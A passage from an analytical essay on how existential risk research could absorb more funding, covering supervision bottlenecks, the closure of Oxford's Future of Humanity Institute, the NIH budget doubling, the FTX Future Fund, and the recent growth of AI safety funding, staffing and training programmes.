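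Secure jobs are also scarce. FHI hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of them, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg, who worked there from 2006 until it closed, says this was deliberate, because Oxford can hardly ever dismiss anyone and short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. But established professors, the people who could supervise others, have little reason to give up permanent posts for jobs that would probably end within three years.

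No journal covers the whole field. Jehn and colleagues found that *Futures* publishes work on the field's foundations and *AI & Society* publishes work on AI and on reasoning about risk, but neither is a common outlet for the rest of the field's work. So a young researcher who writes about food supplies after a nuclear war must impress editors, and later appointment panels, who may know nothing about the field. Sandberg recalls that outside academics on FHI's panels limited whom it could hire in its early years.

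Newcomers also struggle to find a question they can answer. The forum author who repeated Bostrom's dung beetle count complained in 2019 that few open questions were listed anywhere, few classes taught the subject and few reliable methods existed. Jehn and colleagues cite two reviews of methods for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Both found that some methods are clearly better than others and that the field often relies on flawed ones. Without a standard method like those an epidemiology student can learn and apply to a new disease, a student of existential risk may have to work one out first.

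Sandberg writes that FHI's vacancies attracted great interest, but that many applicants were too focused on narrow topics and didn't want to connect their work with anyone else's. In 2018, FHI set up a programme that gave promising young researchers two years to learn how to work in the field. This suggests that a good degree in a neighbouring subject wasn't enough preparation.

Some of these shortages would be easy to fix. Starting a journal takes a year or two, and a list of open questions costs almost nothing. A donor could endow professorships, which would make the field safer to join. Training supervisors takes much longer, so their supply is the most likely limit on how fast the field can grow.

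### Whether money or supervision is scarcer

The balance between money and supervision has changed several times. In FHI's first years, money was the tighter limit. The institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and Sandberg writes that it sometimes took on less relevant work "just to pay the bills". He quotes a complaint that potential donors might hold this work against the institute, even though it did the work only because it lacked donors. A lack of money can therefore make a small field look unable to use money well.

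In 2018, *Bottlenecks and solutions for the x-risk ecosystem* described "extensive funding available" and asked why so little was happening. Three years later, *How to turn money into AI safety?* reported a rumour that donors had money they would happily spend on AI safety but couldn't, perhaps for lack of training, research groups or people to vet proposals. It suggested that talented people were not scarce, but that the field lacked organisations ready to take them on.

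Both complaints came up again in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024), which summarised more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers. So many junior people had entered AI safety that mentoring and management were plausibly the biggest bottleneck again. But donors had less money than before and far more projects to choose from, so an extra grant would probably achieve more than it would have a few years earlier.

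These two claims are compatible, because organisations can be short of different things. An AI safety group may have applicants whom nobody has time to supervise, while an experienced nuclear researcher may not have the money to pay her existing staff. Todd estimated that philanthropic funding for nuclear security totalled perhaps $30 million, almost none of it from the effective altruism movement. He also thought that research on some newer questions about AI, such as how society should use systems that reliably do what their developers intend, couldn't yet take in many people.

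Commenters on *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* disagreed about how far the shortages had eased. One guessed that there were now enough experienced managers for some to return to research, as Todd had noticed several doing. Another described organisations for which money was scarcer than labour, since they would give many hours of valuable staff time to a survey but baulked at its cost of about $10,000.

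Funders can also limit how fast the field grows. Open Philanthropy has only so many staff to assess proposals, and assessing a small grant in an unfamiliar area takes time they could spend on a much larger one elsewhere. Giving Open Philanthropy more money wouldn't solve this. Todd suggests that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy's budget. One reply was that a new foundation would pay for some projects that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway, which would reduce the benefit.

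All this evidence comes from people who work in or close to the field, and many of them depend on its donors. Todd doesn't name the people he spoke to, and nobody has measured how many good projects go unfunded or how many grants are wasted. But the opinions fit the changes in funding. Complaints about a lack of mentors and organisations were loudest when funding was plentiful, and concern about money returned after a major donor collapsed in 2022.

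### How quickly supervisors can multiply

A simple model shows how much the shortage of supervisors could slow an expansion. Suppose the field recruits nobody who is already trained. Each supervisor takes on *s* trainees a year, a share *r* of them stay, and those who stay can supervise others *d* years after they start.

The people who become supervisors this year began training *d* years ago, when the field had fewer supervisors. If the field has been growing steadily at a rate *g*, it had only e<sup>−*gd*</sup> times as many then as it has now. The growth rate must therefore satisfy

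*g* = *s* × *r* × e<sup>−*gd*</sup>

The values in this example are invented but plausible. Each supervisor takes on one trainee every two years (*s* = 0.5), half of the trainees stay (*r* = 0.5), and those who stay can supervise after five years (*d* = 5). The five-year delay reduces the field's growth rate from 25 per cent a year to about 13 per cent, because 0.25 × e<sup>−0.65</sup> is about 0.13. At that rate, the field takes about 18 years to grow tenfold and about 35 years to grow a hundredfold.

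| Assumptions | Growth rate | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 13% | 18 years |
| Each supervisor takes on twice as many trainees | 19% | 12 years |
| Trainees can supervise after three years | 16% | 15 years |
| Trainees can supervise after eight years | 11% | 22 years |
| 3 per cent of supervisors leave or retire each year | 11% | 20 years |

Doubling the number of trainees each supervisor takes on doesn't double the growth rate, because when a field grows faster, a larger share of its people are too new to supervise anyone. It may also lower the quality of training, since a supervisor who takes on one trainee a year, each for five years, has five at a time instead of two or three. The results could change if short training programmes, like those in AI safety, prepare people much faster, or if AI agents take over some junior work.

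The field has grown faster than the model allows. Its output of papers rose by about 23 per cent a year between 2010 and 2023. The model's equation uses continuous growth, so the comparable rate is 21 per cent, which compounds to 23 per cent over a year. For the field to grow that fast through training alone, each supervisor would have to produce more than twice as many lasting recruits as the model assumes.

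Part of the gap may come from the change in vocabulary or from each researcher writing more papers. The rest probably comes from recruiting people from other subjects.

Recruiting trained researchers from other subjects makes the field grow much faster, because they can supervise at once instead of waiting five years. If the field each year recruits experienced people equal to 12 per cent of its existing supervisors, it gains 12 supervisors from outside and about 9 through training for every 100 it already has. It then grows at 21 per cent a year, and a tenfold increase takes 11 years instead of 18.

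More than half of the field's new supervisors would then come from other subjects, so a funder who wants the field to grow faster has to accept more displacement. The model also assumes, optimistically, that recruits can supervise at once. From her first day, an epidemiologist could supervise a thesis on how a disease spreads, but she might need some years to judge which questions about human extinction are worth a student's time.

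If the field doubled its supervisors once through recruitment and then went back to training its own, it would reach ten times its original size after about 14 years, only four years sooner than it would without the recruitment. The recruits' first students would still need five years before they could supervise anyone.

FHI grew from a director and three researchers in 2006 to around 40 staff in 2019, though the comparison is rough because the later figure includes administrators. It grew this quickly by hiring people whom other departments had already trained.

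A third way to grow is to leave most of the training to other subjects. A student could take a doctorate in machine learning or climate science, where supervisors are plentiful, and join the field afterwards. She would still need guidance on what to study, but far less than a beginner would. The other subject would pay to train her and then lose her, as it would any graduate who left for a company.

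Growth also creates commitments to the people being trained. In the model's baseline case, a field with 100 supervisors has about 92 people in training who would stay and become supervisors within five years. If the field's funding stops rising, there will be almost no new posts for them.

### The doubling of the US medical research budget

Something similar happened in medical research when the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from $14 billion to $27 billion between 1998 and 2003. Jaffe strongly supports more money for research, but in *Double research funding?* he argued that these increases, which he put at almost 15 per cent a year, had hurt scientists.

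The increase followed a well-organised campaign. Sampat's *Doubling Down* describes how supporters tested their messages in opinion polls, placed articles in newspapers across the country and recruited leading scientists to make the case. Sampat considers the results mixed at best. Medical schools expanded and hired many young researchers whose salaries depended on winning grants. The agency was under pressure to spend each year's money quickly. When the increases ended in 2003, more scientists had to compete for limited grants and jobs.

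This can happen even if a budget doesn't fall. Suppose an agency gives grants of $1 million a year for four years, and its budget rises by 15 per cent a year for five years and then stays level. Each year it must first pay for the grants it has already awarded, and only the rest can go to new ones.

| Year | Budget | New grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $100 million | 25 |
| 1 | $115 million | 40 |
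| 2 | $132 million | 42 |
| 3 | $152 million | 45 |
| 4 | $175 million | 48 |
| 5 | $201 million | 66 |
| 6 | $201 million | 42 |

In the sixth year, the budget is twice what it was at the start, but the agency awards a third fewer new grants than the year before. Meanwhile, students who started their doctorates during the boom are beginning to apply for grants. The agency could reduce this shortage by saving some money in the good years, but it can't easily do so if it has to spend its budget each year.

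The economists Freeman and Van Reenen concluded in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the rapid rise and the slowdown after it caused "substantial adjustment problems in the market for research". They also found that the extra money hadn't fixed long-standing problems with scientific careers, which were likely to put young people off. The paper came out in 2009, when Congress was considering large increases for physics and engineering. SSTI summarized its main lesson as favoring steady, long-term increases over rapid ones.

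Early-career scientists suffered most. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Research Boomerang*, a summary of an earlier article by the same economists, quotes one researcher calling the aftermath a "completely new category of nightmare". Senior scientists kept winning follow-up grants while the agency turned newcomers down, so many junior researchers stayed in other people's laboratories indefinitely. The average age of a first-time grant holder rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. The share of grants going to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22 per cent in 1980 to 3 per cent in 2005.

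The doubling can't have caused most of that change, which began decades earlier, but even that much money failed to reverse it. The Wilson Quarterly also reports that the economists propose favouring the younger of two equally good applicants, because she has more years left to use what she learns. This reasoning is even stronger in a field short of supervisors, since a grant to a young researcher also helps to produce a future supervisor.

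*The Research Boomerang* adds that the enlarged workforce made breakthroughs at about the same pace as before. That would be expected if returns diminish as a field grows, but the claim about breakthroughs is hard to test because there is no agreed way to count them, and five years is a short time to judge research that may take decades to produce a treatment.

The NIH budget grew by about 14 per cent a year, and the end of that growth caused serious trouble even though biomedical research had plenty of supervisors. Existential risk research has lately been growing by 23 per cent a year with far fewer supervisors, so a larger share of its people would be in training if its funding levelled off. A donor who announced a tenfold increase could avoid the worst of the trouble by spreading the money over ten or fifteen years and saying in advance when the funding would stop rising.

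### The FTX Future Fund

In the NIH case, funding stopped growing but continued. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future, disappeared altogether. Its main backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened in February 2022, planning to give away at least $100 million that year, and by its own account had committed about $130 million within four months.

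That is about two-thirds of the $200 million assumed here to be the existential risk field's total annual funding, although some of the grants paid for things other than research. Possible recipients were excited. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that every other person in FHI's building seemed to be travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based.

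FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 after using its customers' money. The fund's staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would never be paid. According to Todd, donors as a whole had less money in 2024 than before the collapse, and the field depended even more heavily on Open Philanthropy. Ough says that Bankman-Fried's fraud harmed the reputation of the people and organisations associated with him, including FHI.

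The fund found plenty of people willing to accept grants, but that is easy to do, and nobody can tell whether they would have used the money well. A grant holder who has hired two assistants still has to train them, and the fund collapsed after less than nine months, before most of this work could produce results.

The episode is better evidence of the danger of relying on one donor. People who had left jobs for a promised grant lost their income through no fault of their own. Researchers with secure posts will remember this when the next large donor invites them to change fields, and may ask for money in advance or a guaranteed job to return to. Either would make fast recruitment more expensive.

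### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI, by contrast, had money it could not spend. In 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million, compared with the little over £4 million that its main backers had together given it up to 2016. Sandberg reports that the donation behind the grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. But the faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped most hiring, so much of the money remained unspent.

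FHI wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and appoint people from many disciplines, which was very different from how the faculty worked. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. One small grant took 308 emails to get into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

New recruits also had to fit into the university's pay scale, so a donor couldn't attract them by offering higher salaries. According to Ough, a philanthropist offered during the pandemic to fund expanding FHI's COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world. The work required outside software engineers, and the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

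In 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), with occasional exceptions. Researchers left as their contracts ended, and FHI couldn't replace them. By June 2022, it had no more staff than in 2017. In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. On its website, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy".

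The university has never explained in detail why it closed FHI. In a statement printed by the Oxford Times, it said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It also acknowledged the institute's contribution to an emerging field and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. When Ough sent a list of specific questions, the university replied with the same statement.

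FHI was partly to blame. Sandberg admits that it "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. He also thinks it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who once worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university's complaints, as Ough reports them, were mostly minor, such as staff travelling without risk assessments and forgetting to cancel a visitor's SIM card, which left the faculty to pay the bill.

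Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, also criticised Bostrom's management when he resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more independence, which was badly received in Oxford.

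In January 2023, Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had made racist claims about intelligence, along with an apology, because a critic was about to release the email. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university later denied any link between the email and FHI's closure, and gave a lack of capacity to manage FHI as its reason. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the scandal can't have started the decline.

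If Bostrom's account is right, FHI's closure is a clear example of a limit set by the host institution. The institute had money and plenty of applicants, but the faculty couldn't or wouldn't process the appointments. By then it was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers. A medical school used to large grants and outside contracts might have coped better.

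But the limit didn't affect every group equally. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and has since done well as an independent organisation.

An independent organisation can hire more easily than a group inside a university, but it usually can't award doctorates, so it relies on universities to train most of its future researchers. A donor who wants more supervisors will therefore have to work with universities. The donor would be sensible to agree on the number of posts and pay for extra administrators before announcing a large grant. The donor could also divide the money among several departments, so that the expansion could continue if one faculty stopped hiring.

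## What happened when AI safety research grew?

AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, has already had close to the tenfold increase in funding that Moorhouse and colleagues proposed. They estimated philanthropic giving at less than $150 million a year in about 2023, and funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Only part of this work concerns existential risk, but no other part of existential risk research has received as much new money or as many new people, so its growth is a test of both arguments.

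### How much it grew

The 2026 total is the sum of the estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory compiled by the non-profit funding platform Manifund. The directory gives about $570 million for 2025.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
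| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The total is a rough estimate. Some funders give money to others on the list, so the table counts some money twice. Longview's $200 million was a target on a web page it has since removed, and the OpenAI Foundation hasn't published a list of its grants for this work. But even if the total were a third lower, funding would be about eight times the 2023 figure.

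The largest entry is also the best documented. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The money covers technical AI safety, security, and "fieldbuilding", which includes training and events, so a good deal of it pays for things other than research.

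The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Manifund lists some of their outside giving. Nvidia has promised computing power valued at $250 million over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' joint body, set up a fund that raised a little over $10 million and seems to be winding down.

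The government programmes on Manifund's list are smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million, part of it from companies and philanthropists. Two US federal research agencies jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work.

Staff numbers have grown more slowly than funding. An informal tally in September 2025, based on organisations' websites, put the staff of AI safety organisations at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022, or growth of about 40 per cent a year. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy.

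The tally both overcounts and undercounts AI safety staff. It lists one non-profit twice and counts too many safety staff at some broad institutes. It also misses people who work on AI safety at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety. A researcher at one Californian university centre said the tally listed 10 people in his group when the right number was about 18.

A third measure is the number of papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, shown in the table below. A language model classified every accepted paper by its title and abstract, marking those about misalignment or the risks of advanced AI. Papers about fairness or factual errors went into other categories.

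| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | AI safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A broader definition gives a far larger literature. ETO's *AI safety*, a statistics page from a Georgetown University project that tracks research, lists 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, nearly a hundred times as many as the three conferences accepted in those years. Even so, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data to the end of 2023, finds that safety is a very small part of AI research.

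The broad literature also grew much more slowly. American output rose by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO, while the conference count rose 41-fold. Much of the research that ETO counts as safety therefore predates the boom, and some of the boom may be the same people applying familiar methods to newer, more powerful models.

### What other AI research lost

AI research on other subjects also grew. The three conferences accepted 6,518 of these papers in 2023 and 11,505 in 2025, an increase of 77 per cent. If safety research had kept its 2023 share of accepted papers, they would have accepted about 190 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744. The extra 560 or so are less than 5 per cent of that year's papers, which is roughly the most that other AI subjects can have lost at these conferences.

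AI safety is an easy test of whether existential risk research can grow without disrupting other work, because commercial AI is booming. A subject whose conferences nearly double in two years can lose some people to safety without anyone noticing. Moral philosophy isn't growing that fast, so similar losses there would be easier to notice.

Most of the new safety papers came from people with no visible link to the organisations that call themselves part of AI safety. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a traceable connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five out of nine in 2019. The true share is higher, because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and only part of each paper's acknowledgements. But it would have to be more than three times the measured share for most of the papers to have a connection.

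The most likely explanation is that AI researchers stayed in their jobs and changed topic. They didn't have to change much. Nearly half of the safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or training models to behave as intended, and both topics interest people who want to build better products. This fits Myers's finding that scientists rarely move far from their earlier work. Topics that matter mainly to people worried about catastrophe have hardly appeared at these conferences. Only nine papers in eight years were about AI control (limiting the harm that misbehaving models can do).

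A university loses very little when a researcher switches to AI safety within her job, since she stays and keeps teaching. She gives up the paper she would otherwise have written, probably on another question about AI. Nobody has traced individual authors, though, so some of the safety papers may come from doctoral students who have only ever worked on safety.

Safety donors paid for little of this work directly. Of about 2,300 safety papers, 120 credit Coefficient Giving (under its old name) in their acknowledgements, and no other philanthropic funder is credited in more than about ten. Universities, governments and companies presumably paid for most of the rest from money they would have spent on AI research anyway. So the growth redirected existing budgets, but mostly within AI research, which had enough money to absorb the change.

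Some people in safety organisations also came from neighbouring causes, a move that takes nothing from academia. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* attributes the growth up to 2024 partly to newcomers and partly to organisations that redirected their effort, such as Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit that started a think tank on AI policy.

The growth of AI safety research may affect other subjects more from now on, because donors have begun deliberately recruiting from them. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Mathematics has many able researchers but few at that level, so even a small institute, if it succeeds, could harm the subject out of proportion to the number of people it recruits.

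Coefficient Giving has paid for the expansion without cutting funding for its other causes. It says it is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. Its spending on biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

### From universities to companies

Most of the staff in the 2025 tally work outside universities. University groups account for about 130 of the 620 people it lists in active technical research, or roughly a fifth. This probably understates the academic share, because academics are the most likely to work on safety without belonging to an organisation that calls its work AI safety.

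Companies have hired many AI researchers from universities, but AI safety can explain only a small part of that hiring. In 2023, US businesses spent more than 400 times as much on AI research and development as philanthropists gave to AI safety. One tally lists a combined 90 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Even if the true number were several times larger and all of them had come from universities, most of the researchers companies hired would still have been hired to make AI more capable or to build products with it.

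Safety research could still add to the loss, because a professor who would not leave her university to improve a chatbot might take a company salary to make one safer. These figures don't measure how many people made that choice. Donors are also pushing up salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to ask for larger budgets so that they can pay more and "compete for top talent" with other employers, including universities.

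Researchers who move to companies don't always stop training others. Google DeepMind staff are authors on 107 of the conference safety papers, but the company led only 42. OpenAI staff are authors on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Many of these people were advising work led elsewhere. Some also supervise newcomers through fellowships such as MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which lists mentors from all three companies on its website. AI safety may therefore keep a supervisor even when a university loses a machine-learning professor.

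There is also some movement in the other direction. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. In September 2026 it launched a programme to find and fund founders, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

### Training programmes

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the numbers for the summer of 2026:

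| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

There is clearly no shortage of people who want to enter AI safety, but it is harder to tell whether there is a shortage of good ones. Mentors' groups ranked 63 people who went on the waiting list instead of receiving an offer, so MATS could apparently have made about 50% more offers without accepting anyone the mentors hadn't ranked. But mentors ranked fewer than a quarter of the applicants who reached them. They may have thought the rest too weak, or they may have ranked only as many as they had time to supervise.

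The selection process is also unreliable, so some rejected applicants would probably have done well. In MATS's (2026) overview of several cohorts, information from applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. A standard coding test predicted who would get in but not how well they would do.

Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. If the programme had been running out of good applicants, the ratings might have fallen. But mentors who grade fellows against their own expectations could give steady ratings even if the fellows were getting weaker.

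MATS says on its website that 75 per cent of fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In an earlier call for applications, MATS (2026) reported 527 alumni and said that 80 per cent of those who graduated before 2025 were working in the field. It also said that a tenth had co-founded AI safety start-ups. These are the programme's own figures, and some of its fellows would have entered the field without it.

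A 2025 alumni survey published by MATS (2026) is less informative than it looks about where alumni went. Of the 106 people in its table, about 95 per cent were at AI safety organisations and 81 per cent at leading AI companies. Both figures can be right only if most people were counted in both categories, and the accompanying summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, from 50 to over 80 per cent. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

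Programmes like this can grow a field much faster than doctoral training. Three cohorts of 120 would produce 360 fellows a year. If three-quarters stayed in the field, they would add 270 people annually, more than 40 per cent of the technical staff in the 2025 tally. The real gain would be smaller because some fellows already work in it. Still, the supervision model's assumptions about trainees per supervisor and retention look too cautious for AI safety.

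A few months with a mentor can teach a newcomer to run experiments, but there is little evidence that it teaches them which experiments are worth running, so it may be longer before they can supervise others. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, thinks growth depends on strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers, and that their scarcity has made the field's programmes and job market very selective.

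### Money that waits for staff

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 piece by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. But it says very few people can find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

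The post also reports that many important gaps had drawn no good applications, so the team had begun to design new organisations itself and look for people to run them. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and the team had closed one of its open calls to make time for it.

A commenter doubted that funders had to wait before giving more money. He named five existing organisations, including MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time evaluators, who distribute millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if their choices are good, a much larger funder should be able to do the same.

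The author of the post replied that there were several reasons why a good organisation might still want money:

- It might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving.
- Its next project might be worthwhile but not good enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It might have received a grant recently and since found new uses for money.
- It might be waiting for somebody to assess it.

Only the second of these limits what the field can usefully absorb. The last two limit the funder, and hiring more grantmakers or trusting outside evaluators would ease them. The commenter's proposal would distribute money faster, but mostly to organisations that already exist. It would do little for the gaps nobody has applied to fill.

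Small projects were still short of money in the same year. One $1 million round listed by Manifund received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the round funded 33 of those. A donor with a billion dollars can't easily help the other 58, because small grants take up too much staff time. Several new schemes are meant to fund projects like these. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000 each.

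By September, Coefficient Giving had changed its process so that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The grant for Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving has also made more of its largest grants in 2026 than in all earlier years combined, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It still says that staff time limits what it can do, and that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them".

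Funders have found willing recipients, as the FTX Future Fund did, but this doesn't show that the field can use the money well. Most of the large grants are only a few months old.

The ratio of money to people shows signs of strain. Philanthropic funding was about $510,000 for each person in the 2025 tally. If the workforce grew by another 40 per cent in 2026, expected funding would be about $1.2 million each. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, though it had only ten technical staff in the 2025 tally. FAR.AI, another research non-profit, had 15, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that it raised more than $30 million in 2025 alone.

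Some of this is less alarming than it looks, because large grants often cover several years and experiments on advanced models need a lot of computing power, which a donor can buy without training anyone. But some of the money will go to higher salaries for people who were already doing the work. Higher salaries produce more research only if they attract or keep people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

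The expansion also depends heavily on one source. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected total for 2026, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of its two main donors, separately provides nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) remarked that almost all the big funders had supported the subject for years, and that public attention to AI had brought in few new ones. A few new funders have appeared since, including a German investor who committed €50 million over three to seven years.

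### Whether AI agents can replace scarce staff

If AI agents could do research on their own, a field short of trained people might grow by buying computing power instead of hiring. Two studies from the summer of 2026 give early and rather different evidence on whether this works.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August that automated researchers had mitigated ten target alignment failures, cases in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. This is useful work that safety teams do all the time. But an agent given a failure to fix doesn't have to decide what is worth studying, and it can test each attempt against a known problem. The result is therefore only weak evidence that automated researchers can deal with failures nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones existential risk researchers worry about most. A fix that works in today's models also may not work in more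 capable ones.

Kirgis and colleagues set a more open-ended task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original researchers rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

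Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. The judges had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach, and newer models have come out since. Even so, the results fit the shortage that funders and training programmes describe, because the agents could do the engineering, which junior researchers can already do, but fell short on the judgement that the field gets from its senior people.

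How much AI agents can increase a researcher's output depends on how much supervision they need. Suppose a researcher spends a quarter of her time choosing questions and checking results, and agents take over the rest of her work without adding to that time. She can then produce four times as much. If agents' work takes twice as long to direct and check as her own, she can produce only twice as much. A field with few good supervisors would run short of supervision early.

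Agents may help sooner with the routine work of running a field. MATS already uses language models to screen its applicants and score their materials, work that would otherwise take mentors many hours. In 2026 this cut 2,203 applications to 804 before any mentor chose among them.

According to MATS, the combined score distinguished fairly well between applicants whom mentors later ranked and those they did not. When one applicant from each group was compared, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. That figure is inflated because low scores kept many applicants from reaching the mentors. Among those who did reach them, it was 68 per cent. A score that good can save mentors time on weak applications, but they still have to choose among the stronger ones.

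## Would a larger field study the most important risks, and study them well?

More money and staff will help only if the new work deals with the most serious risks. Bostrom feared that established disciplines might instead spend new funding on minor risks that suited their existing methods. Some of the field's critics, by contrast, think existential risk research has learned too little from established disciplines, and that growth would spread the mistakes of a small group with unusual values.

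### Why new money may pay for familiar work

Suppose a foundation offers $1 million for research on global catastrophic risk, and a volcanologist who studies ordinary eruptions wants to apply. She has instruments, trained students and a good reputation among the people who review her proposals. To find out whether a gigantic eruption would cause famine on other continents, she would have to spend years learning about crops and trade, and would publish little in the meantime. It would be much easier to describe her current project as a step towards understanding gigantic eruptions. Reviewers may prefer that proposal too, because they know how to judge its methods.

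A volcanologist could honestly ask a foundation for existential risk funding to study ordinary eruptions, because that research does shed some light on large ones. But the foundation would be paying for work she was going to do anyway. If half of the extra money in a tenfold budget increase went to projects like hers, the amount of research on existential risk would rise only 5.5-fold.

Relabelling of this kind hardly disrupts other subjects, since the volcanologist stays in her department. But that is only because it changes so little.

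Some evidence suggests that the field's ideas spread in this shallow way. Jehn and colleagues found that researchers in many disciplines bring up existential or global catastrophic risk as a discussion point in work that is mainly about something else. Research on food supplies after a catastrophe is an exception, because it grew directly out of the field's founding texts. The growth of AI safety also fits Bostrom's warning, since few of the new conference papers covered topics that matter mainly to people worried about catastrophe.

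Asteroid research seems to count against his argument. It has mature methods and deals with a natural hazard, the kind Bostrom considers a small part of the danger, yet few papers on asteroids use the field's terms. But the label has brought little money, so asteroid researchers have had little reason to adopt it. A tenfold increase in funding would give them a reason to.

### Careers that reward caution

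The philosopher Adrian Currie, who worked at CSER, has an account of scientific careers that helps to explain why researchers would respond to new money in this way. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, he describes a "cold" search as one that tries the answers closest to what the researcher already expects. Most people, for example, would continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9 because they expect a simple pattern, although nothing in the sequence requires it. A "hot" search jumps to more distant answers. Currie calls a research community creative if it is likely to explore a wide range of answers.

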